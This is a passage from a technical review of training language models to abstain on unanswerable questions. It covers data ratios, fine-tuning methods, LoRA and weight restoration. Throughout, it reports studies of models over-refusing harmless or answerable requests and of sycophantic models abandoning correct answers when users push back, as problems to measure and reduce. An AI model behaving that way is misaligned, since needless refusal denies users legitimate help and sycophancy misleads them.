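where $\pi$ is the share of unanswerable questions. With 50% in training and 5% in use, $k$ is 19. A question with a 10% chance of being unanswerable has true odds of 1 to 9. The model treats the odds as 19 to 9, which is a probability of about 68%.

A model that always gives its most likely response will abstain once this inflated probability passes 50%. In the example, that happens when the true chance is 5%, so the model abstains on any question that looks even slightly more doubtful than average. Clear cases hardly change. For example, if a coding request has a 0.1% chance of being unanswerable, the inflated probability is only 1.9%. The calculation predicts over-abstention on borderline questions but doesn't cover broken code.

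Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, call $k$ the over-sampling ratio. They studied decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, on 26 datasets. When they trained on equal numbers of two classes that naturally occur in unequal numbers, dividing the trees' odds by $k$ cut the error rate by a relative 10.6% and made results worse on only one dataset. They warn that $k$ must be calculated from odds. Dividing the shares, 50% by 5%, would give 10 instead of 19.

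Changing the ratio does not make a model better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Suppose an unfamiliar name appears in 80% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones, and the model has no other cue. After training on equal numbers of both kinds, it abstains whenever it sees such a name. If 50 of the 1,000 questions it then receives from users are unanswerable, it correctly declines 40 of those and needlessly declines 190 answerable ones. If only 5% of its training questions had been unanswerable, an unfamiliar name would raise the probability that a question is unanswerable to only 17%, and the model would answer everything.

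Which outcome is better depends on how bad each mistake is. Balanced training suits a developer who considers answering an unanswerable question 19 times as bad as declining an answerable one. That weighting may be reasonable for questions about drug doses but is probably too cautious for pub quizzes.

The Trust-Align models in *DeclineCraft* behaved much as if their threshold for abstaining had moved. The smaller one abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before the training, but it also abstained on 395 answerable ones. Those 395 were only slightly harder than average, since other model configurations answered 65.7% of them correctly, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions.

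### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that unanswerable questions look the same in training and in use, and that answerable ones do too. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) states this as the condition for correcting a classifier by reweighting its output. Abstention data often violates this assumption. For example, if the unanswerable questions in training are about invented creatures, but those from users omit a necessary detail such as a dog's weight, the signs that a question is unanswerable have changed, and no single reweighting factor can correct for that.

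The model's probabilities also need to be accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident, so the developer needs to calibrate their probabilities before adjusting them. Even then, the developer has to know how often users ask unanswerable questions, which can differ greatly between a medical service and a general chatbot.

Fine-tuning may also stop before the model has learned the training proportions. If the starting model almost always answers, a short run may only weaken that tendency. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model toward whichever response earns more reward, so the model need not reproduce the proportions of the data.

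Where the assumptions roughly hold, a developer can correct a bad ratio without retraining. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes training a model to begin each response with one of two markers, one for refusals and one for ordinary replies. The text that follows usually agrees with the marker. To undo a factor of 19, the developer would subtract $\ln 19$, about 2.9, from the log-odds of the refusal marker. The method also allows a separate marker for each of five kinds of refusal, so a developer could correct each by a different amount.

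### Unanswerable mathematics problems

The most detailed test of the ratio is the reinforcement learning experiment by Shi and colleagues, whose effect on accuracy at a 10% share appeared earlier. They started with 40,307 competition problems and asked OpenAI's o3-mini model to make unanswerable versions in one of five ways:

- removing a necessary fact, such as the length of a charity race that pays by the kilometre
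- making a fact vague, so that "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20"
- adding an impossible condition, such as a machine that produces cans every 0 minutes
- asking about someone the problem never mentions
- deleting the question itself

The researchers instructed o3-mini to avoid giveaway words such as "unspecified" and to leave a problem alone if no plausible change would work. Two of them then checked 300 random samples. They judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes successful, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, which often left the problem solvable or broke it in an obvious way. If some of o3-mini's failed changes also left the problem solvable, training rewarded the model for refusing solvable problems, and raising the share of altered problems would add to these errors.

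Every training problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The model earned a reward of 1 for correctly solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, so the total number of problems stayed the same.

The table gives approximate percentages. The refusal rate is the average over three sets of unanswerable questions, and accuracy is the average over five sets of solvable problems.

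| Starting model | Refusal, 1% share | Refusal, 10% | Refusal, 30% | Refusal, 50% | Accuracy, 0% share | Accuracy, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | under 20 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20 | over 80 | over 80 | over 80 | 50–53 | 50–53 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15 | 15 | 90 | 95 | 49 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20–25 | 75 | not given | 98 | 36 | 25 |

Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had almost no effect. One likely reason is that a model must happen to refuse before it can be rewarded for refusing. Each training step used 1,024 problems with one attempt at each, so about ten were unanswerable. A model that refused 10% of those would have been rewarded for refusing about once per step.

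When 10% of the examples were unanswerable, three of the four models learned to refuse, and the two instruction-tuned ones often did so within 50 of the 200 steps. The smallest model needed a 30% share. At the 10% share, its score on the small set of 2023 competition problems fell by 10 points. Over-abstention is an unlikely cause because the model refused only 1% of the altered competition problems in the test, so chance is a better explanation.

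Making 50% of the problems unanswerable lowered accuracy by about ten points in two of the models. Part of this drop may be over-abstention, since the reward favors refusing hard problems. If a model could not detect unanswerable problems at all, a 10% share would make refusing more rewarding than answering only on problems it solves less than 11% of the time. At a 50% share, refusing would be more rewarding on every problem it sometimes gets wrong. But replacing half of the problems also halves the practice in solving them, and the accuracy scores do not separate this effect from refusal. A control with the same number of solvable problems and no unanswerable ones would help separate them.

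The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are less clear than they appear in the table. Shi and colleagues describe its accuracy as relatively stable across the shares, but when discussing the training curves they list it among the models with more noticeable decreases.

Refusal also spread beyond mathematics. With a 10% share, the same model refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their uncertainty. However, this test is weak in the same way as R-Tuning's, since it included no answerable questions.

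### Other experiments on the ratio

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, ran a similar test with supervised fine-tuning. They kept the training set at 20,000 factual questions and varied the share whose target was an answer rather than "I don't know". As that share rose, the model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and a set of science questions, and weaker on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. An and colleagues conclude that abstention fine-tuning can't eliminate over-abstention and hallucination at the same time.

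Studies have found different optimal ratios. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) tested shares of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30%, in steps of two points, for a model that answers banking questions from retrieved documents. A share of 22% gave the best balance. Above 26%, the model declined too many questions that the documents answered.

In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model receives image, audio and text records about several people and must find the one who matches a photo, voice or description. A question is unanswerable if that person is absent. Before training, the model answered 34.0% of answerable questions correctly and abstained on 39.6% of unanswerable ones. Reinforcement learning with no unanswerable examples raised correct answers to 43.0% but reduced abstention to 0.6%. With nearly equal numbers of both kinds, correct answers fell to 24.3% and abstention rose to 63.0%.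 The researchers preferred an answerable-to-unanswerable ratio of 1:0.6, or 37.5% unanswerable, which kept correct answers close to the starting level.

The best ratio depends partly on how many of the test questions are unanswerable. In the *Omni-Persona* test, 48% were, and the model with balanced training scored 43% overall, while the model that saw no unanswerable examples scored 23%. If only 5% of users' questions were unanswerable, the same accuracy on each type of question would give the balanced model 26% and the other model 41%. Weiss and Provost found a similar dependence in decision trees, where training on the natural proportions usually gave a low error rate, while balanced training did well on a threshold-independent measure of how well the model ranks cases.

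The reward scheme also matters. With the ratio fixed at 1:0.6, three reward schemes in *Omni-Persona* gave correct abstention rates between 8.4% and 28.8%, all below the starting model's 39.6%.

### The threshold for counting a question as known

Many developers set the ratio indirectly, by choosing a rule for deciding what the model knows. R-Tuning, for example, judges each question by a single answer. Cheng and colleagues usually required ten correct answers out of ten, which classified 55% of the TriviaQA test questions as unknown. They also tried the nine looser thresholds, from one to nine correct answers.

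After supervised fine-tuning, a higher threshold led to fewer correct answers and more correct refusals. The sum of the two, which Cheng and colleagues call the truthful rate, rose. They recommend a high threshold for truthfulness and a low one for helpfulness. The truthful rate calls for some caution because it counts any refusal of a question labelled unknown as correct. At the strictest threshold, those questions include ones the model gets right nine times out of ten.

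A stricter threshold adds refusals and also removes the less certain questions from the answerable set, which makes the remaining ones easier. Because both changes happen together, the experiment can't show which one made the model more cautious.

With the strictest threshold fixed, Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of training Llama 2 7B Chat:

- Supervised fine-tuning used the labelled questions directly.
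- DPO began with supervised fine-tuning on half of the data. The researchers then built preference pairs from the other half.
- Best-of-ten sampling used the preference pairs to train a scoring model, which picked the best of ten responses.
- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, trained the language model to score well on the same scoring model.
- Instruction relabelling combined the datasets from all ten thresholds and put a confidence level in each prompt, so that a user could later ask for more or less caution.

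The table shows the results as percentages of all test questions.

| Method | TriviaQA, right answers | TriviaQA, correct refusals | TriviaQA, truthful | Natural Questions, right answers | Natural Questions, correct refusals | Natural Questions, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 19.8 | 41.7 | 61.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 15.9 | 54.0 | 69.9 |
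| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 20.9 | 45.6 | 66.5 |
| Best of ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 20.6 | 47.4 | 68.0 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 23.1 | 42.1 | 65.2 |
| Instruction relabelling | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 15.4 | 56.9 | 72.3 |

DPO gave 10.7 points more correct answers on TriviaQA than supervised fine-tuning, although both started from the same labelled questions. The training method can thus matter as much as a large change in the ratio. In DPO, a preference pair directly penalizes "I don't know" on a known question, while supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the correct answer.

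At this threshold, DPO alone sometimes left the model unable to reproduce the standard refusal, and the truthful rate was only 66.1%. Adding the supervised loss with a weight of 0.01 raised the truthful rate to the 77.9% in the table.

The more cautious methods performed better on Natural Questions, which fits the odds formula. About 75% of those questions were unknown to the model, compared with 55% on TriviaQA, so $k$ is about 0.4 and a model trained on TriviaQA should abstain too little. The same preference training that helped on TriviaQA would then make this problem worse.

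Results also vary with model size. After supervised fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needlessly refused 10.8% of the test questions, compared with 19.2% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and its truthful rate was higher, at 80.6%. But the training data for larger models also contains fewer "I don't know" labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference comes from better self-knowledge or from the smaller share of these labels. None of these experiments tested coding or mathematics.

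### Evidence from safety refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how adding more refusals of harmful requests to the fine-tuning data affects a model. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal, into 20,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. They then fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon base models, which are now several generations old, on this data.

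The models became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. General capabilities barely changed. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B scored 77.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, compared with 77.2% without any. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it scored 79.3%, compared with 79.7%. The share of its replies that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model went from 30.2% to 33.0%, which is within the noise.

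The damage appeared on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. The version with 2,000 safety examples was overly cautious on more than half of 50 such requests. Even with a standard error of 7 points, that is a serious problem, and it did not show up on any of the general benchmarks.

The 2,000 safety examples made up only 9% of Bianchi and colleagues' training mixture. But nearly all the training requests that sounded dangerous were paired with refusals, so the model could do well in training by refusing requests that contained words like "kill". Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Adding more Alpaca instructions would have lowered the 9% share without correcting that shortage.

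The wording of refusals still matters when the training data contains more of them. When Kim and Kim repeated their safety experiment with up to 2,048 harmful requests instead of 256, training on explanations alone still led to the fewest needless refusals at every size.

### Closely matched answerable questions

The ratio that matters for a given question is the one among training questions that look similar to the model. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions about drug doses that leave out the patient's weight, and 9,000 answerable questions, only 10 of which concern doses. Unanswerable questions make up 10% of the dataset but 99% of the dose questions, so a model can fit the data almost perfectly by declining to discuss doses. Adding 9,000 answerable questions about capital cities would lower the overall share to about 5% but leave the share among dose questions at 99%. Replacing 990 of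 the original unrelated questions with dose questions that state the weight would instead lower the share among dose questions to 50% and keep the overall share at 10%.

A matched answerable question resembles an unanswerable one in topic, wording and length but has an answer. The best match differs only in the detail that makes the other question unanswerable. If the unanswerable question asks for the dose for a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram but omits the dog's weight, the matched question would give the weight as 12 kg, and the target would be 60 mg. The model can then tell the two apart only by checking for the weight. Some developers build such examples, as with the contrast set in CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with.

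The difficulty of the answerable questions matters for the same reason. If they are all easy and the unanswerable ones look hard, a model can learn to decline whatever looks hard. It would then abstain too often on difficult mathematics or code, even if most of the training examples were answerable. Shi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by altering some of their solvable competition problems to make them unanswerable. However, each altered problem replaced its original, so the model did not train on both versions.

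Difficult answerable questions can also do harm if their labels are unreliable. An and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The probe's predictions were only a little better than chance near its dividing line, where known and unknown questions overlap. The researchers then split the data into quarters by distance from that line and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different quarters. Their reliability score, which combines performance on known and unknown questions, was 77.6 on TriviaQA for the farthest quarter, 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest.

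Keeping only clear cases has its own drawbacks. When An and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct documents that contained the answer, the model answered 71.2% of the questions correctly without further training, 61.0% after R-Tuning, and 51.5% after training on the clearest questions. The last version also gave fewer wrong answers, however. Being too selective also leaves little training data. With Qwen3-8B, keeping only the farthest 6.25% of the examples lowered the reliability score on TriviaQA to 68.1.

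Questions can be hard to tell apart by their wording and still have certain labels, so these findings don't necessarily count against using matched questions. The two prednisone questions are nearly identical, but it is clear which one has an answer. Matching is harder for gaps in a model's knowledge. Questions about the headquarters of two airlines are worded alike, and the difference is that the model knows one answer and not the other. If nothing in the model's internal state indicates which answer it knows, the pair produces the conflicting labels that CRaFT tries to remove.

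Retrieved documents create another kind of uncertain label. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of questions whose documents did not contain enough information, partly because they had learned the answers in training. Training a model to decline whenever the documents fall short would discard many of these correct answers. *Sufficient Context* also tested fine-tuning with several ways of choosing which questions got "I don't know" as the target, including one that chose only from questions with insufficient documents. The models often gave more correct answers afterwards, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

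Matched pairs are also useful for testing. Some of the unanswerable questions in UnknownBench, which *Stick to What You Know* uses, are ordinary questions with nouns replaced by invented concepts. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports dual accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one. A model that abstains at random half the time, and is right whenever it answers a solvable question, would score 50% on each kind of question but 25% on dual accuracy.

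## Adapters, selective updates and weight averaging

Mixing in other data still lets all of a model's weights change during fine-tuning. A developer can also limit that change directly, either by training only a few of the weights or by moving the fine-tuned weights part of the way back to their original values.

### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, which freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

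$$W=W_0+s\,BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then $B$ is 4,096 × $r$ and $A$ is $r$ × 4,096, where $r$ is the rank of the adapter. The constant $s$ scales the adapter's effect. At rank 16, the adapter has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training normally begins with $B$ at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the starting model.

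After training, the developer can add $s\,BA$ into the original matrix or keep the adapter separate. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that one server can hold many separate adapters and choose among them for each request. An operator could therefore switch an abstention adapter on for factual questions and off for coding. With the adapter off, the model is identical to the starting model, so none of its capabilities are degraded. But it is hard to tell which requests need the adapter, since a coding request can also have a false premise, such as a library function that does not exist.

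An abstention adapter may also work poorly on new kinds of question. Luo, He and Qin (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. When they trained this judgement into LoRA weights, its accuracy fell by 22 points on datasets outside the training data, and it did worse than asking the model whether the passage was sufficient. Their method instead froze the weights and read the judgement from a direction in the model's activations. It was right 83% of the time on familiar datasets and lost less than 3 points on new ones.

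### Why a small adapter can change behaviour a lot

The product $BA$ has as many entries as the original matrix, so a LoRA update can change all 16.8 million of them. A low rank limits how varied the changes are, but not how large. At rank 1, the adapter is a single column $b$ and a single row $a$. For an input $x$, it adds

$$s\,b\,(a\cdot x)$$

to the matrix's output. Suppose that adding $b$ makes "I don't know" more likely, and that $a\cdot x$ is large for short factual questions. If it is 80% as large for short coding requests, those requests get 80% of the same push. This adapter has only 8,192 trainable numbers, or 0.05% of the matrix, but with a large enough scale it could make the model decline almost everything.

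In one experiment, LoRA preserved very little of the models' original tendency to abstain, even though it trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, taught new facts to two chat models that had previously admitted ignorance when appropriate. They then asked questions that neither model should have been able to answer, and people judged the responses. After full fine-tuning, neither model ever acknowledged its ignorance, whichever of three sets of facts it had learned. After LoRA, the rate was between 0% and 15.2%.

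Shen and colleagues also prove that if a model's tendency to abstain varies smoothly with its output, abstention can change by at most a constant times the average distance that the model's final internal activity moves on unknown questions. The number of trained weights does not appear in this limit.

### Whether LoRA forgets less or only learns less

A model that learns less from new data usually forgets less too, so LoRA's lower forgetting is informative only when LoRA learns the new task as well as full fine-tuning does.

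Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. They trained the model on code or mathematics and measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science.

After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the HumanEval problems and had a general average of 54.5%. LoRA at rank 256 learned less, solving 22.4% of the problems, but it also forgot less, with a general average of 61.7%.

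Their experiment with coding instructions is more useful because LoRA and full fine-tuning learned equally well. LoRA at rank 256 scored 49.8% on HumanEval and full fine-tuning scored 49.7%, but LoRA still forgot less. LoRA learned less at the ranks most developers use, scoring 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the data.

LoRA had no such advantage in mathematics. After training on mathematics instructions, the best GSM8K scores were 63.4% for LoRA and 64.2% for full fine-tuning, and the general averages after 16 passes were 56.7% and 55.9%. Biderman and colleagues judged full fine-tuning the better trade-off here. It reached its best score after four passes, while LoRA took eight, and forgetting tended to grow with every pass.

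The difference between the two subjects makes it hard to predict what will happen with abstention data. Abstention datasets are also much smaller, so LoRA may learn them as well as full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets when the adapter covered all layers and had enough capacity for the data. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning.

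A rough calculation suggests that adapter capacity will rarely limit abstention training. Thinking Machines cite an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and put the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. An abstention dataset with 8,000 targets of 10 tokens each would then contain about 80,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, enough to store about 6 million bits. The adapter could memorize every target, so a low rank alone would not stop the model from learning too much from the refusals.

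Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate can make LoRA seem to preserve more of a model's original ability than it does. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both will probably undertrain the LoRA model.

Thinking Machines' explanation of why LoRA learns so well also gives a reason to doubt that it prevents interference. They argue that early in training, an adapter on all layers has approximately the same dot products between the gradients of different examples as full fine-tuning. One of these dot products measures how much training on abstention interferes with coding. If the approximation holds, LoRA should harm coding about as much as full fine-tuning does for the same early progress on abstention. Differences could still develop later, as the weights move further.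 Thinking Machines measured only learning, so their experiments do not test whether LoRA reduces interference.

Other studies confirm that models still forget considerably when trained with LoRA. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA made the model substantially worse at its earlier skills. Adding a penalty for changing weights that mattered for those skills recovered about 4 points. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell as researchers used LoRA to teach it more new facts.

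The closest test on honesty data is in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024). Chen, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B Chat to stop abandoning correct answers when a user objects. Full fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the model kept when challenged from 18.9% to 84.1%, but lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 33.9% to 25.3%. With LoRA at rank 16, the model kept 79.7% of its correct answers, and its GSM8K accuracy rose to 37.9%.

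LoRA learned slightly less by this measure, but the 4.4-point gap seems too small to explain a 12.6-point difference in mathematics. LoRA did better on a second measure of sycophancy, the rate at which the model refused to apologize for its answer (70.0%, against 61.6% for full fine-tuning). This is fairly good evidence that LoRA can preserve more ability at a similar level of honesty. But the training data included mathematics problems, which may have helped the GSM8K scores, and the comparison covers only one model from 2023. It also concerns sycophancy, where the model should keep answering, so LoRA may behave differently when the targets are refusals.

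### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked inside the trained matrices for the cause of LoRA's forgetting. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how strongly the input points along the singular vector $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of the singular vector $u_i$ to the output.

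Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing parts. LoRA often added strong new ones, which Shuttleworth and colleagues call intruder dimensions. They classify a singular vector $y_j$ of the trained matrix as an intruder if it is unlike every singular vector $x_i$ of the original:

$$\max_i \cos(y_j,x_i)<\epsilon$$

The researchers choose the threshold $\epsilon$. A vector can have low cosine similarity with every original singular vector, even though together they span the whole space. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each one.

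To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each trained matrix, leaving everything else unchanged:

$$W=W_0+\Delta W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma u v^\top$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the LoRA update, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the intruder that remains. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, keeping 30% of each intruder removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text, and reduced test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original parts of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the improvement did not come merely from shrinking the matrix.

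Intruders also help explain why LoRA sometimes loses its advantage. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy on the new task. But with high learning rates, it developed more intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Models trained with a scale of $s=8/r$ also had more intruders and forgot more than those trained with $s=2$, although they learned the target tasks equally well.

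A developer with two abstention adapters that perform equally well could choose between them by counting intruders, which requires no test data. However, the correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 for RoBERTa but only 0.59 for Llama 2, so testing coding and mathematics directly would still be more reliable.

Repeated training is a particular risk. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. The model forgot earlier tasks faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Abstention training often follows several other stages, so a developer who merges an adapter at every stage could accumulate the same kind of damage. Keeping the adapters separate avoids this damage.

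### Training only the parts that affect sycophancy

LoRA usually adds changes throughout the model, while Chen and colleagues' method, supervised pinpoint tuning, trains a small number of existing attention heads. These components gather information from other parts of the text, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them.

The researchers find the relevant heads by swapping their outputs between two versions of a conversation:

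1. The model answers a question, and the user replies, "I don't think that is true, are you sure?" In the other version, the user says, "I do think that is true, are you sure?"
2. The researchers record what every head produces in both versions.
3. They rerun the first version with the output of one head replaced by its output from the second.
4. They measure how much this reduces the model's preference for beginning its reply with "Apologies" rather than "Yes", and average the effect over many conversations.
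5. They repeat this for every head and rank the heads by their effect.

About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. As a check, the researchers disabled the highest-ranked heads one after another in Llama 2 13B, replacing each head's output with an average value. The model's apology rate fell from 100% to 18%.

They then trained only the top 32 heads in the 7-billion-parameter models, 64 in the 13-billion model and 192 in the 70-billion model. The training conversations taught the model to defend correct answers and fix wrong ones. In the table, "answers kept" is the percentage of initially correct answers that the model kept after a challenge. The other columns show accuracy on general tests.

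| Model | Training | Answers kept | StrategyQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 21.2 | 37.0 | 24.7 | 16.5 |
| | Full | 80.0 | 20.1 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| | Pinpoint | 80.3 | 43.8 | 23.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 | 23.2 |
| | Full | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 | 18.3 |
| | Pinpoint | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 23.7 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
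| | Full | 86.1 | 56.0 | 45.3 | 8.9 |
| | Pinpoint | 91.3 | 63.8 | 51.2 | 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 63.6 | 65.8 | 42.6 | 29.3 |
| | Full | 78.5 | 8.2 | 32.5 | 20.1 |
| | Pinpoint | 84.7 | 66.7 | 43.8 | 36.0 |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy at least as much as full fine-tuning in all four models, and it caused almost none of the loss in general capabilities that full fine-tuning did. Its largest drop on the general tests was 2.4 points, or about four HumanEval problems.

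Full fine-tuning probably reduced ability less than the scores imply. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, so blind guessing would score about 50%. Mistral's score of 8.2% suggests that the model usually failed to give a yes or no that the scoring program could recognize. Users would still notice this problem, but it may be easier to repair than a loss of reasoning.

It is less clear whether choosing the right heads helps preserve general capabilities. When Chen and colleagues trained 64 randomly chosen heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, the model still kept 74.1% of its correct answers when challenged, compared with 86.7% for the selected heads. Selection made the training more effective and more consistent, but most of the improvement occurred without it. The model with randomly chosen heads also answered slightly more questions correctly before being challenged, 49.5% against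 47.0%. Chen and colleagues report no GSM8K or HumanEval scores for random heads, so training any small set of heads might protect those skills equally well.

Chen and colleagues also argue for selecting weights carefully from a comparison in which they reset a random 98.7% of the fully fine-tuned model's weight changes to zero. The model's GSM8K accuracy was 26.9%, nearly as low as before the reset. But the procedure, DARE, also multiplied the remaining changes by about 78 to preserve their combined effect, so it is unsurprising that most of the damage remained. The result does not show what would have happened if only those random weights had been trained from the start, but it does confirm that changing few weights does not prevent damage if the changes are large.

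The reduction in sycophancy was also confined to conversations like those in training, which makes the small side effect less impressive. On separate tests in which users stated their opinions, the 13-billion-parameter model agreed with the user 83.5% of the time before training and 81.3% after pinpoint tuning. Full fine-tuning did about as well, at 80.7%.

No comparable study seems to have located the heads involved in abstention and trained only those. The swapping procedure needs two nearly identical prompts that call for different responses. Matched questions, such as the two about the dog's prednisone, could serve as these prompts, at least for abstention due to missing information.

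### Restoring weights after fine-tuning

A developer can also let all the weights change and then restore some of them to their earlier values. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* uses this approach to repair models that stopped admitting ignorance after training on a specialist subject. Honesty recovered sharply after only 60 steps of abstention training, which suggested a smaller repair might be enough.

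The method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR), needs 128 honesty examples and 128 examples from the specialist task. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix.

1. For each neuron, the researchers average the squared gradient of the loss over the honesty examples, and separately over the task examples. A large value means that small changes to the neuron have a large effect on the loss.
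2. They combine these two importance scores, $h$ for honesty and $t$ for the task, into a priority of $h\log(h/t)$. Using natural logarithms, a neuron with $h=4$ and $t=1$ gets 5.5. If it is equally important for the task, so that $t=4$, it gets zero.
3. They select the half of the neurons in each matrix with the highest priority, then keep only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning moved the selected neurons most. This leaves 20% of the weights.
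4. They return these weights to their values before the specialist training.
5. They adjust the restored weights slightly, because the other 80% have changed in the meantime. The adjustment brings each layer's output on the honesty examples closer to what it was originally.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones, averaged over five tests. Accuracy is measured on HotpotQA.

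| Repair | Refusal gap (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| Supervised abstention training | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the specialist training | 5.7 | 29.2 |
| DPO | 37.4 | 29.0 |
| HCNR | 42.6 | 30.3 |
| HCNR with random neurons | 36.3 | 29.6 |
| HCNR without the final adjustment | 33.1 | 30.4 |

HCNR gave the largest gap and lost only 0.4 points of accuracy, while supervised abstention training lost 3.6. Mixing in refusals seems to have taught the model to decline almost regardless of the question. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it catches with the share of its refusals that are justified, was about 67% on three of the tests. A model that refuses every question would score 66.7% on a test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

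As with pinpoint tuning, choosing neurons at random gave part of the benefit, widening the refusal gap by 5.2 points, compared with 11.6 for the selected neurons. Using task scores in the selection also protected accuracy on the specialist task, which fell to 28.3% when the researchers chose neurons by their importance for honesty alone.

These experiments measure accuracy on the specialist task, not on unrelated skills such as coding. In principle, a developer could use the same method in reverse and, after abstention training, restore the weights that matter most for coding and least for abstention. This would work only if coding and abstention depend on different weights, and the developer would have to choose in advance which skills to protect.

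Shen and colleagues try to prevent the loss instead. They freeze most of the weights, chosen at random, and add a KL penalty on questions about invented people or things. The models still admitted ignorance on 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions after learning the new facts. Shen and colleagues report that both parts of the method were necessary.

### Averaging the starting and trained weights

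Weight averaging is simpler because it needs no decision about which weights matter. If $\theta_0$ is the full set of starting weights and $\theta$ the set after training, the averaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

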